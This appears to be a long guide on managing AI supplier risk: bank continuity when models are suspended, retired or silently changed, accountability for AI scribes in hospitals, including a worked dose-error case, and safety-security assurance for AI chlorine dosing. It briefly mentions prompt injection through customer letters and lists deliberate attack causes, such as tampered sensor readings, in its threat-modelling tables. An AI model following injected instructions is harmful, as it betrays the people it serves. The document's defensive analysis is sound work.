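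The notice may not reach the bank. Anthropic emails customers who connect their software directly to its service. It tells those who use a cloud platform to check the retirement dates themselves, and Amazon's Bedrock platform sets its own dates. A bank that bought a finished product depends on the vendor to pass the news on. For example, Make, which sells office automation software, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still calling Claude Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 after that date would fail.

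That retirement happened during the Fable suspension. A bank with Opus 4 as its backup for Fable would have lost the backup three days after the main model.

### Outage, withdrawal and silent change

Continuity plans often have a single entry for "AI unavailable". That entry covers both suspension and retirement, which need different remedies, and leaves out a model that stays available but starts to behave differently.

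| Event | What the bank sees | Likely warning | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service is down | Requests fail for minutes or hours, then work again | None | Automatic retries, a second route to the same model, staff who can take urgent cases |
| The model is withdrawn | Every request to that model fails, though the supplier's other models may work | About 60 days for a retirement, none for a government order | A validated replacement and a tested exit plan |
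| The model behaves differently | Answers keep arriving as usual | Sometimes short notice, sometimes none | Version pinning, regression tests, monitoring of results |

A control that helps with one of these events may not help with another. Reaching the same model through a cloud platform helps when the supplier's own service is down, but in June the cloud platforms lost access to Fable too. Keeping a second model ready doesn't help if nobody notices that the first has changed.

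### Version pinning

A bank can pin a model version by having its software request the model by its full name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. If the software uses a more general name, the supplier may be able to substitute a newer model without any change to the bank's software. AI Central's blog post *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation describes its pinned names as frozen copies. It also reports that OpenAI's names Sol, Terra and Luna each stand for a level of capability, and that the model behind each name can change.

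Pinning a model version postpones any change until that version retires. The bank can use that time to test the replacement, provided requests for the retired model return an error instead of being redirected. Google planned to redirect requests for two of its models. From 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro would go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A bank that missed the announcement would get no error message, but the model's answers, speed and price would change.

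Pinning a model's name doesn't freeze the safeguards around it either. Fable came back in July under the same name but with a new filter, which sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A bank that checked only the name would have missed the change. Anthropic tells users when a request is rerouted and admits that the filter stops more harmless coding requests than before. A group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests and reported that the debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified that figure, and coding tests are weak evidence of how a model handles customer complaints.

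Staff who use a chat application have even less control. IT之家's *Anthropic 宣布 10 月 29 日从模型选项中移除 Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave users of its individual plans two weeks' notice that it would remove Claude Haiku 4.5 from the menu and switch them to Haiku 5.5. Business plans and direct connections kept the old model. A bank should check whether any of its processes depend on an employee's personal subscription.

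### Regression tests on the bank's own cases

A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. The bank keeps a set of its own past cases with known correct outcomes, runs them through the old and new versions of the model, and compares the results case by case. A supplier's published benchmark can't replace this test, because two models with the same benchmark score may fail on different cases.

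Suppose a bank uses a model to sort customer cases and draft replies, and tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 past cases. The old version gets 960 right and the new one 940, with 40 cases going from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen in about one in 70 tests. For a bank with 5,000 cases a day, the drop of two percentage points would mean 100 more mistakes a day.

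Testers should then read the 40 cases. The bank might accept the loss in return for a cheaper or faster model if the cases are scattered across every subject, but it probably shouldn't if 30 of them are from customers reporting a death in the family.

The test should also cover whatever else the bank's software relies on, such as the layout of the answer and how often the model refuses requests. Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. A bank that had kept the temperature low for repeatable answers would see errors until it removed the setting. It would then need to run each test case several times to learn how much the answers vary.

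If the bank runs the full set only when a supplier announces a change, it will miss unannounced changes, so it could also run 200 cases every night. If a new filter diverted 2% of the bank's cases to another model, about four of the 200 would probably go to that model, and the software could flag them if it recorded which model had answered.

### Validating the replacement before it is needed

A bank that plans to switch to another model in an outage has a backup only if it already knows how well that model does the job. Its staff wrote instructions for the old model and set approval limits based on that model's errors. A replacement may perform better on average and still approve a type of refund that the old model always passed to a person. Banks would find such differences through validation, which they already require for the models in their inventories.

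If validating a replacement takes three weeks and the bank starts only when its main model becomes unavailable, an outage as long as Fable's would end before the validation did. During the outage, the bank could either use a model it hasn't checked or let cases pile up.

A new model may also come with different contract terms. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, which it describes as a change in policy. A bank that has promised its customers shorter retention couldn't immediately switch to such a model, however well it performed, so it is better to check for such conflicts in a contract review before an outage.

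A backup can also become outdated if it sits unused, so the bank can send it a small share of live work, perhaps 5% of cases, to keep the connection, passwords and instructions in use. The bank should also ask how much work the backup's supplier would accept at short notice, since other banks would be switching at the same time. In February 2026, members of the Bank of England's advisory group on AI discussed how concentrated computing capacity could limit firms' ability to respond to a disruption.

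### A backlog of 63,000 cases

Suppose the staff at the bank with 5,000 customer cases a day can handle 1,500 of them without AI. If the model becomes unavailable and the bank has no validated replacement, the backlog grows by 3,500 cases a day and reaches 63,000 after 18 days.

Whether the bank can tolerate this depends on a limit it should have set beforehand. Suppose its board has decided that no customer should wait more than five days for a reply. Staff can clear 7,500 cases in five days, so the backlog passes the limit early on the third day. By day 18, a customer at the back of the queue would wait 42 days if the model remained unavailable. If the bank can process 5,500 cases a day once the model returns, it can clear only 500 more than it receives each day, so the backlog takes about four months to clear.

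The bank can use the same figures to work out how good the backup has to be. To stay within the limit for 18 days, the backlog can grow by no more than about 417 cases a day. The backup then has to handle roughly 3,080 cases a day, or 62% of the total, so the harder ones can go to staff. This assumes the backup takes over immediately. If switching takes two days, the backlog will already be 7,000, and the backup will have to handle almost all of the 3,500 cases a day that staff can't. A modest backup may therefore be more useful than an excellent one if it is ready at once and the other takes two days to set up.

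Staff could also take the most urgent cases first. If 500 of the 5,000 cases concern blocked cards or suspected fraud, a capacity of 1,500 cases a day is more than enough for those. But the bank may have relied on the missing model to identify the urgent cases. A simple form on which customers tick "my card is blocked" would identify some of them without AI.

### What the Digital Operational Resilience Act requires

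The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers technology services generally and has no separate rules for AI, but access to a model hosted by a supplier would normally count as one of these services. Its strictest duties apply to critical or important functions, those whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

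Firms have to keep a register of all their contracts for technology services and show which ones support those functions. For the contracts that do, they also have to list any subcontractors that effectively underpin the service. If the bank bought its case-handling software from a vendor that uses Claude, Anthropic could belong in the register even though the bank has no contract with it.

Firms must test their continuity plans and the systems behind critical or important functions at least once a year. Larger or riskier firms selected by authorities must also undergo a simulated attack on live systems at least every three years. A continuity test that includes a day when the model is unavailable could expose the model's dependence on one supplier, which a simulated attack is unlikely to do.

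For services that support these functions, a firm needs an exit plan that is documented, sufficiently tested and regularly reviewed. The plan must identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move to them without disrupting its customers. The contract must require the supplier to keep delivering the service during a transition period.

That clause would help with a retirement or a dispute but wouldn't have kept Fable running, because a supplier can't promise to disobey its government. Viswanathan and Wadehra (2026), in *Building Resilience In The Age Of Export-Controlled AI*, point out that contracts for the most advanced models typically excuse the supplier when a regulator orders it to stop. A bank's exit plan should therefore cover an order that ends the service the same evening.

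### Reliance on a few suppliers

When one bank loses its model, its customers can go elsewhere, but that is harder if many banks use the same model and all fall behind at once. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which monitors risks to the world's financial system, reported that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. It proposed that authorities measure how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a firm could replace the supplier. It also acknowledged that this dependence is hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems keep changing.

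According to Lewis Silkin, three companies accounted for 79% of the relationships with cloud and computing providers reported in the British survey, a higher share than for model providers, and firms described many of the cloud relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace. These are shares of relationships rather than of work, so they don't show how much work would stop if one company failed.

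Regulators have since given more direct advice. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board consulted on 12 sound practices for adopting AI, which cover supplier concentration and business continuity (Orrick, 2026). In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, wrote a letter urging firms and technology companies to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (quoted in The Record).

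Rohit Jain, deputy governor of India's central bank, warned that a shared dependency could spread errors as well as disruption (Panda, 2026, *Common tech dependencies could amplify financial system risks*). For example, ten banks might use the same model to sort complaints, and an update might make it miss those about hidden fees. Each bank would see a small dip in complaints, which it might put down to a quiet month, while customers of all ten went without an answer.

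### Whether to pay for a second supplier

A second supplier protects a bank against an outage, a withdrawal or a price rise at the first. The rating agency Moody's suggests working with several suppliers or using open-source models, according to Eastern Eye's *Why Moody's is warning banks not to become too dependent on AI*. The cost is mostly labour, because the bank has to write, validate and retest everything twice. If keeping a backup ready costs $600,000 a year and an 18-day outage would cost $3 million in overtime and compensation, the backup pays for itself only if such an outage is likely more than once every five years, a rate nobody has enough history to estimate well.

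Using two suppliers makes security worse in some respects, because there are two sets of access keys to steal and two companies holding customer data. An attacker who hides instructions in a customer's letter also has a second model to try. Going by the July benchmark of prompt injection, a bank that switched from Claude Opus 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in an emergency could face ten times the risk just when its staff were busiest.

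Using fewer, larger suppliers also has advantages. CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank thinks large providers can make banks more resilient, because they often have early access to the best AI models and know how to use them. However, the ECB also found that about a fifth of cyber incidents at euro-zone banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside providers.

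A cheaper option is a second model from the same supplier. That would have been enough in June because Opus 4.8 stayed available, but it wouldn't help if the supplier's whole service failed. An open-source model on the bank's own computers would keep working in both cases, though Viswanathan and Wadehra doubt that banks will pay for the hardware to run large models themselves. A small model that only picks out urgent cases needs far less hardware. With staff handling 1,500 cases a day, it might protect the customers who would be harmed most by a delay.

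For the full 5,000 cases, a second supplier is justified if the process is critical and the bank can't meet its waiting limit any other way. The bank should then check what the two suppliers have in common, because two models that run in the same company's data centres can fail in the same outage, and two American suppliers can receive the same kind of order on the same evening.

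## Who answers for AI that a hospital buys

Customers know to call the supplier when it withdraws a model, but it is harder to know who should act when a model makes a mistake that hurts a patient. The hospital chose the product, a vendor built it (often on a third company's model), and a doctor or nurse approved its output.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) is a detailed attempt to divide up the work. The Council is an industry body that advises the US government, and more than 480 hospitals, insurers, device makers and other organisations belong to its cybersecurity group. The guide is voluntary. It covers only AI that hospitals buy, so the many hospitals that develop some of their own need separate rules for that.

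### Doing a task, being accountable and being liable

When a vendor releases an update to a hospital's note-taking tool, a technician may install it, but the chief information officer may be accountable for it. That means explaining to the board why the hospital installed the update and putting things right if it was a mistake. If the update harms a patient, a court may decide who is legally liable and must pay compensation, which could be the hospital, the doctor, the vendor or several of them.

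A hospital can settle the first two questions for its own staff with a responsibility matrix, often called a RACI, which lists who does each task, who is accountable, who is consulted and who is informed. The matrix can't settle liability, because an injured patient never agreed to it. A contract can make the vendor repay the hospital, but it doesn't normally stop the patient from suing either of them.

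### The seven phases

The Council divides the life of a purchased system into seven phases, numbered 0 to 6. The last column applies them to an AI note-taking tool, or scribe.

| Phase | What the hospital does | Example for a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| 0: justify the use | Decides whether it needs AI and rates the possible harm | Asks whether ordinary dictation software would do |
| 1: assess the vendor | Checks the training data, security, bias and the vendor's own suppliers | Finds out whose model drafts the notes |
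| 2: negotiate the contract | Agrees who owns the data, how updates work and who helps in an incident | Forbids the vendor to train on patients' conversations |
| 3: install and test | Looks for ways to attack or misuse the system, tests it away from live records and trains staff | Plays it consultations with noise and strong accents |
| 4: monitor | Tracks errors and retests after updates | Counts how often doctors correct a dose |
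| 5: respond to incidents | Contains the harm, investigates and restores a safe version | Switches off the part that writes doses |
| 6: retire or replace | Recovers its data and makes the vendor delete its copies | Moves the doctors to another tool or back to typing |

A hospital may already have AI that nobody assessed, so it can't just start at phase 0 and work through the list. The Council describes medical devices that gained AI through a software update, and records systems in which someone switched on a new AI feature. It wants hospitals to assess these products retrospectively. Under its sample policy, AI features in purchased software stay switched off until a governance committee has reviewed them.

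Monitoring lasts longest and takes the most work, partly because an update can reset a product's security settings to their defaults. A hospital that retests only the accuracy of the notes could then miss a new route to patient data.

### Four levels of impact

In phase 0 the hospital rates how much harm the system could do. The table gives the Council's examples and the controls it adds at each level.

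| Level | What a failure could do | Examples | Controls added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Almost nothing, because users easily spot and correct errors | Word prediction, email autocomplete, scheduling of meetings | Security and privacy review, user training, a plan for human oversight and one for downtime |
| Medium | Harm one patient or transaction, though people review all outputs | Decision support where the clinician decides, help with billing codes, supply forecasts | Validation, monitoring, contract terms on updates and incidents |
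| High | Harm several patients or disrupt a department | Automated dosing recommendations, triage, automatic denial of insurance claims | Formal evaluation, checks for bias, tested fallback procedures, a full vendor questionnaire |
| Critical | Kill someone or disrupt the whole organisation | Diagnosis without a doctor's review, AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps | A written clinical safety case, continuous alerts, possibly independent validation |

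Some of the examples overlap. A sepsis model could be rated medium because a clinician makes the final decision, or high because the Council lists "predictive models influencing treatment planning" at that level. When any part of the work fits a higher level, the hospital should use that level. Regulatory approval doesn't lower the rating.

The Council also offers a scoring method, with 0 to 3 points each for patient safety, influence on clinical decisions, autonomy, sensitivity of the data, and bias. A total of 5 to 8 is medium and 9 to 12 is high. A reviewer might give a scribe 3 for safety because it writes down drug doses, 3 for data, and 1 for each of the others, for a total of 9, which is high. A colleague who gave it 2 for safety would rate it medium and require fewer controls.

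The scribe seems to fit the definition of the medium level, because clinicians are supposed to review every note. If they don't, it belongs at a higher level. The rating depends on how carefully clinicians read the notes when they are tired, which the hospital may never have measured. When the score and the definition give different levels, the Council tells hospitals to use the higher one.

### The responsibility matrix

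The Council's matrix covers 36 activities, and these are some of the decisive ones. The "business owner" is usually the head of the department that uses the tool.

| Task | Who does it | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the possible harm | Security team and business owner | Chief information security officer |
| Negotiate the contract | Legal and procurement teams | General counsel |
| Check that the tool works in this hospital | Business owner and quality or clinical engineering staff | Business owner |
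| Test an update | IT team and business owner | Chief information officer and business owner |
| Watch for drift and bias | Business owner and data analysts | Business owner |
| Detect and classify an incident | Security or IT operations staff | Chief information security officer |
| Respond to it with the vendor | Incident response team and vendor | Chief information security officer and general counsel |
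| Return to an earlier version of the model | IT team and vendor | Chief information officer and business owner |
| Notify a regulator | Regulatory affairs and compliance staff | General counsel and chief compliance officer |

The business owner's role is the best part of this arrangement, because the head of a clinic can find out whether notes are getting worse and security staff can't. The vendor has to help with incidents, but the hospital's managers remain accountable for them.

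Four of the five incident tasks in the full matrix have two accountable people, although a RACI matrix normally has one per task. If the chief information officer wants to keep the current model and the business owner wants to go back to the old one, the matrix doesn't specify who decides.

Clinical leaders are only consulted unless one of them is the business owner, probably because the Health Sector Coordinating Council focuses on cybersecurity. Its governance framework, announced in *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026), covers everything from older predictive models to agents, but deals with clinical safety only where it overlaps with cyber risk. The Council also tells hospitals to run a broader AI governance programme. A hospital that adopted only the two cybersecurity documents would have a thorough process for handling stolen data but a much weaker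 one for handling a wrong dose.

### A wrong dose in a signed note

Suppose a doctor tells a patient to take 15 milligrams of the steroid prednisone a day and prescribes that dose. The AI scribe writes 50 in the note, perhaps because the two numbers sound alike. The doctor has 19 other notes to sign that day and misses the error. Six weeks later, a colleague renews the prescription from the note, and the patient takes more than three times the intended dose. She is hospitalized with dangerously high blood sugar, a known side effect. The scribe's vendor had used another company's language model to write the note.

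AI scribes made errors of this kind in tests for a government purchasing scheme in Ontario. Of the 20 scribes tested, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine included made-up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) reports that the tests used only two simulated consultations. The results therefore can't show how often a typical note is wrong.

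Ontario officials replied that doctors must review the notes and that they had no reports of patient harm involving the roughly 5,000 physicians using scribes, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. But an overdose might never be connected with a note written six weeks earlier, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no patient has been harmed.

### Who can detect the error

The doctor who signs the note has the first chance to catch an error. The Council's sample policy requires clinicians to check any AI-drafted record for accuracy and completeness before signing it. But the errors can be hard to spot. In TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, the physician Rebecca Andrews says that mishearing "do" as "don't" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. An AI scribe also recorded one of her patients as vegetarian after the patient said she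 could try to eat more meat.

Careful review also uses up the time a scribe is meant to save. Doctors who used scribes the most saved a little over half an hour a day, according to a study cited in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). For a doctor with 20 notes a day, an extra 90 seconds of checking per note would take half an hour, nearly all of that saving.

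Suppose 200 doctors each sign 20 notes a day, one note in 1,000 contains a wrong dose, and the doctors catch 80% of those. About four wrong doses a week would still get into the records.

The vendor is unlikely to notice these errors. HealthDay reports that Abridge, a large scribe vendor, told KFF Health News it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and comments. When a doctor misses an error, there is no edit, so the vendor's data would suggest the doctor was happy with the note. The matrix assigns detection to the security or IT operations staff, who would see a working service.

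A pharmacist who compares the renewal with the earlier prescription has a better chance of catching the error. Under the Council's sample policy, staff report inaccurate AI output through the hospital's incident system, which would get the pharmacist's finding to the right people if the form has a place for it. Software that compares the dose in each note with the prescription from the same visit would be better still, because it would have found this error on the first day.

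### Who can stop the tool

Any doctor can stop using the scribe, but doing so protects only their own patients. The Council wants hospitals to suspend a system when the risk of harm outweighs the benefit of keeping it. The matrix has no row for that decision. The sample policy lets the information security department restrict AI whose risks the hospital can't otherwise reduce, but a security officer isn't the best person to weigh the risk of a wrong dose against the time the scribe saves.

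The hospital can restrict the system without shutting it down. The Council recommends steps from limiting how much the system is used, to restricting its inputs, outputs or capabilities, to shutting it down completely. For example, the hospital could have the scribe leave every dose blank for the doctor to fill in but still write the rest of the note.

A hospital may be unable to go back to an earlier version if the model's developer has already replaced it. If it can, the Council wants the hospital to retest the old version briefly, because other systems may have changed since that version was last in use.

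### Who investigates

The incident team and the vendor investigate together. They need the recording, the transcript, the draft, the signed note and the model version. The recording shows that the doctor said 15. The transcript shows whether the speech recognition got the number wrong or the language model changed it. If the vendor deletes recordings after 30 days, the best evidence is gone almost two weeks before the renewal.

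The company that built the language model doesn't appear in the matrix. The hospital has no contract with that company and depends on the scribe vendor for answers. The investigators also need to find other affected patients, starting with every note that contains a dose and came from the same model version.

### Who tells the patient and the regulator

The Council says the hospital should notify affected people in line with the law and its own policy, but no row in the matrix covers this task. If the patient has seen two doctors, each may assume the other will tell the patient. Someone also has to correct the note, or the next doctor may repeat the dose.

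The matrix assigns specific staff to notify regulators, but they may find that no regulator requires a report. The Council lists tools that listen to consultations as outside the remit of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. No one outside the hospital and its approved suppliers saw the patient's data, so the privacy regulator has no breach to investigate.

A hospital could fill these gaps with a few rows of its own, each with one accountable person.

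| Task to add | Who could do it | Who could be accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict or suspend the scribe | Patient-safety lead on duty | Chief medical officer |
| Find other affected notes | Records staff and vendor | Business owner |
| Tell the patient and correct the note | Treating doctor | Chief medical officer |
| Get evidence from the model's developer | Vendor | General counsel |

The duty lead needs authority to act at once and explain afterwards. It would also help if someone outside the department checked its error counts, as in a bank's three lines of defence.

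### Contract terms

Much of this depends on what the vendor has agreed to. The Council reports that some vendors insist on one-sided terms or refuse to sign hospitals' agreements on patient data, but it doesn't give the vendors' reasons. The last column of the table lists objections a vendor could reasonably raise.

| Term | The Council's suggestion | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | 30 days' notice of planned updates, with a right to delay or reject them | Customers often share one version, so each refusal leaves an old one to maintain |
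| Logs | System logs and technical help in an incident, and a right to audit | Logs may reveal trade secrets or other customers' data |
| Performance | A minimum accuracy, and notice within 48 hours if it falls by an agreed amount | Results depend on microphones, noise and speakers the vendor doesn't control |
| Training | No use of the hospital's data to train models without written consent | Notes that doctors have corrected are valuable for improving the product |
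| Incidents | Notice within 2 hours if critical and 24 hours otherwise, and help at no extra charge | The vendor may not know within 2 hours what went wrong |
| Liability | A cap on damages, with exceptions | One injury claim could exceed years of fees, and the vendor can't make doctors read the notes |

If a vendor has 200 hospitals on one version and each can refuse an update, the vendor might have to keep several old versions secure. This is a strong objection to letting hospitals veto updates. A workable compromise would be to let each hospital test updates early and leave the contract without penalty if the results are bad.

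The vendor also can't promise more notice than it gets from its own suppliers. The Council wants 12 to 18 months' notice before a product is discontinued, but a model developer may give only 60 days, as Anthropic does. The contract should therefore treat notice of discontinuing the scribe separately from notice of changing the model inside it.

The objection about performance has some support. In a study TechTarget describes, researchers compared notes from 11 AI scribes with notes that clinicians wrote from the same recordings. The AI scribes did worse overall and were less consistent when the recordings had background noise, speakers in face masks or non-native English speakers. A vendor could fairly ask the hospital to provide decent microphones, but hospitals treat patients with many different accents, so the agreed test should include a range of accents.

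The choice of accuracy measure matters as much as the threshold, because a note with 100 facts and one wrong dose is still 99% accurate. The contract therefore needs a separate limit for errors in drugs, doses and allergies. Under the Council's sample clause on availability, the vendor promises to keep the service running 99.9% of the time (about 43 minutes of downtime a month) and gives the hospital a credit if it doesn't. That clause wouldn't help with these errors, since the hospital gets no credit if the scribe stays online but writes 50 instead of 15.

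The hospital and vendor could agree that the vendor may train its models on notes for a stated purpose and period, after removing patients' identities. The Council accepts that vendors need data to improve their models but wants the hospital to give explicit consent. Patients might still object to a company learning from their conversations.

The Council advises hospitals not to let a liability cap inappropriately limit damages for patient harm caused by AI. Yet its sample wording lifts the cap only for breaches of confidentiality or data security, infringement of intellectual property, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law. The cap would still apply to an ordinary error that injures a patient. If the cap were $500,000 and the prednisone patient won $2 million, the hospital could have to pay the other $1.5 million.

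Another sample clause requires the vendor to cover claims arising from the AI's output, "subject to Customer's proper use." If the instructions require doctors to check every dose, the vendor could argue that a doctor who signed the note without noticing the 50 used the AI improperly. A hospital could ask for wording that protects it when a doctor reviewed the note in good faith but missed an error.

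A requirement works only if the buyer enforces it. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that five of the province's 20 approved vendors hadn't supplied the security threat and privacy assessments that the purchasing rules required. Eleven had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate. If a provincial government approved vendors without these documents, a small rural hospital may struggle to obtain them.

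### What European law assigns

The EU's AI Act puts duties on providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties, the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices.

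| Subject | Provider | Deployer, such as a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Manages the risks, writes the instructions and shows before sale that the system meets the rules | Follows the instructions |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
| Data | Controls the quality of the training data | Makes sure that any input data it controls suit the purpose |
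| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems | Corrects or withdraws the system and reports serious incidents | Suspends a system that presents a risk, and tells the provider and the authorities |

Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident and 10 if someone has died, though most medical device incidents go through the device reporting system instead. The Act makes the hospital responsible for suspending the system, which is clearer than the Council's matrix on this point, but the hospital must still decide which employee can do it.

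The Act also covers the third company, which supplies the underlying model. When a provider builds a high-risk system on another company's model, the two generally need a written agreement on the information and technical access the provider will get. Separately, since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them.

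A scribe that only transcribes and summarises may well not be high-risk, in which case most of these duties won't apply. If the vendor adds treatment suggestions, the scribe may become a medical device. If a hospital began using the scribe's summaries to decide which emergency patients to see first, it would change the tool's purpose to a high-risk one and become a provider itself, with a provider's duties.

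### What United States law assigns

When AI is a medical device, its manufacturer must meet the FDA's requirements before selling it and monitor it afterwards. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. Hospitals have 10 working days to report such a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or such an injury to the manufacturer. The FDA can also approve a plan for future changes to a model, which lets the manufacturer make them without a new application each time.

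Many systems with clinical uses fall outside these rules, including some that support clinical decisions, according to the Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026). The association considers consumer-protection and health-privacy regulators' powers too limited to fill the gap. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at the hospital group MedStar Health, told KFF Health News that there is no federal safeguard for vetting AI scribes. HealthDay reports that the federal health department has proposed dropping rules meant to make AI in medical records more transparent.

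Health data have firmer protection under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. A vendor that handles patient data for a hospital must sign a business associate agreement, a contract that limits what it may do with the data. If the vendor passes the data to a model developer, the two companies need the same kind of agreement. After a breach, the vendor must tell the hospital without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. The Council suggests shortening this to two days in the contract. A hospital can set such a deadline because it has a contract with its vendor, which Services Australia did not have with OpenAI.

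The prednisone patient can ask the hospital to correct her record, and it normally has 60 days to act. HIPAA's breach rules don't cover her case, because nobody disclosed her data improperly.

Louisiana requires clinicians to tell patients aloud before an AI scribe records them, and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. A review rule makes it clear who must check the note, but it may also make it easier to blame that person when the check fails.

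### Who pays

For now, the doctor who signed the note is an obvious target for a malpractice claim. Experts cited in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) say clinicians are ultimately responsible for mistakes in their notes, whether or not AI wrote them. No malpractice case over an AI scribe had become public by September 2026, though some may have settled privately, so courts haven't yet publicly decided how to divide the blame among a doctor, a hospital and two technology companies.

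The American Medical Association (AMA) wants AI vendors and health systems to share liability with doctors. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a brief in which the AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard between patients and AI when they have so little control over how others build and deploy it. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from this change, and its brief isn't law. But the argument fits the prednisone case. The doctor could have read the note more carefully, but had no say in the choice of model, the testing of updates or the lack of an automatic check on doses.

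The AMA still holds doctors partly responsible, telling them in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* to make sure they understand the tools they use. Courts usually judge a doctor by what a reasonable colleague would have done, and Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that this standard could come to include using AI. A doctor might then face a claim for not using a good tool, as well as for relying on a bad one.

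## One assurance process for safety and security: a water-treatment example

An organisation that buys or builds an AI system can use one assurance process in which safety and security staff examine accidents and attacks together. To illustrate the steps, this section uses a fictional water works that wants AI to recommend its chlorine doses. All its figures are illustrative.

Chlorine kills germs in drinking water, but too little can let people fall ill and too much can make the water harmful. The right dose depends on the flow, the temperature and how dirty the water is, because dirt uses up chlorine. The model uses readings from sensors for all three and from an analyser that measures the chlorine left after treatment. It recommends a dose about 27 times a day, or about 10,000 times a year. A separate program with fixed rules checks each recommendation, and an operator then accepts or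 rejects it.

The company takes the model through nine steps:

1. Define the use and its limits.
2. List the harms that could result.
3. Find the causes of each harm, both accidental and deliberate.
4. Choose controls.
5. Test the model and the controls.
6. Argue the case that the system is acceptably safe and secure.
7. Approve the system or refuse it.
8. Monitor it in use.
9. Reopen the approval when something important changes.

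### Use, limits and harms

The limits should be precise enough for staff to notice when someone exceeds them. "Helps with dosing" would cover almost anything. The company could instead write that the model recommends doses of 1 to 4 milligrams per litre, never controls the pump, and handles only river water no colder or dirtier than the water in its training data. When a storm makes the river dirtier than that, the software withholds its recommendation and the operators set the dose themselves.

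The harms go on a single list: illness from too little chlorine, injury from too much, loss of supply, and theft of information that could help an attacker. The list deliberately leaves out causes, because if the safety team wrote "sensor fault leads to a low dose" and the security team wrote "hacker lowers the dose", they could rate the same illness differently without noticing.

### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

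Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that treats an accident as a loss of control, whether or not a part has broken. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive. At the works, the model sends advice to the operator, the operator commands the pump, and the analyser sends the result to the model.

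Next, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing, wrong for the situation, too early, too late, too large or too small. Then they look for causes, including deliberate ones if they use an extension called STPA-Sec. *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the prompts analysts use to find deliberate causes, such as tampered feedback and deliberate congestion of the feedback path.

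| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Dose too low | The training data include few storms | Someone makes the analyser report more chlorine than the water contains |
| Dose too high | Deposits on the analyser make it read low | Someone alters the model's target |
| Change of dose too late | A backup job slows the network | An attacker floods the network with traffic |
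| No recommendation | An update crashes the server | An attacker encrypts the server and demands a ransom |

STPA can also find accidents in which nothing fails, as *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) points out. For example, the model might recommend the right amount of chlorine per minute for the current flow. If the operator accepts the recommendation 20 minutes later, when the flow has halved, the water gets twice the intended concentration. A list of component failures wouldn't include this accident. The company can prevent it by making each recommendation expire after five minutes.

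STPA-Sec focuses on weaknesses more than on attackers. Closing one weakness may stop several threats at once, according to *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020). If anyone on the office network can alter the analyser's readings, the company should protect that connection whether it expects an attack by a criminal gang or a dismissed employee.

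### Finding attacks with MITRE ATLAS

An analysis that starts with unsafe commands can miss attacks that change no command, such as theft of the plant's readings. Threat modelling is better at finding these attacks because it starts with what an attacker might want and works out how they could get it. The company's analysts use MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems compiled by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE. It lists tactics (what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage) and techniques (how they do it), with case studies of real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. For each tactic, the analysts ask which techniques could work at the plant.

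| Attacker's aim | Technique | Example at the works |
|---|---|---|
| Learn about the target | Search public information about its AI | A supplier's brochure names the model and the sensors it reads |
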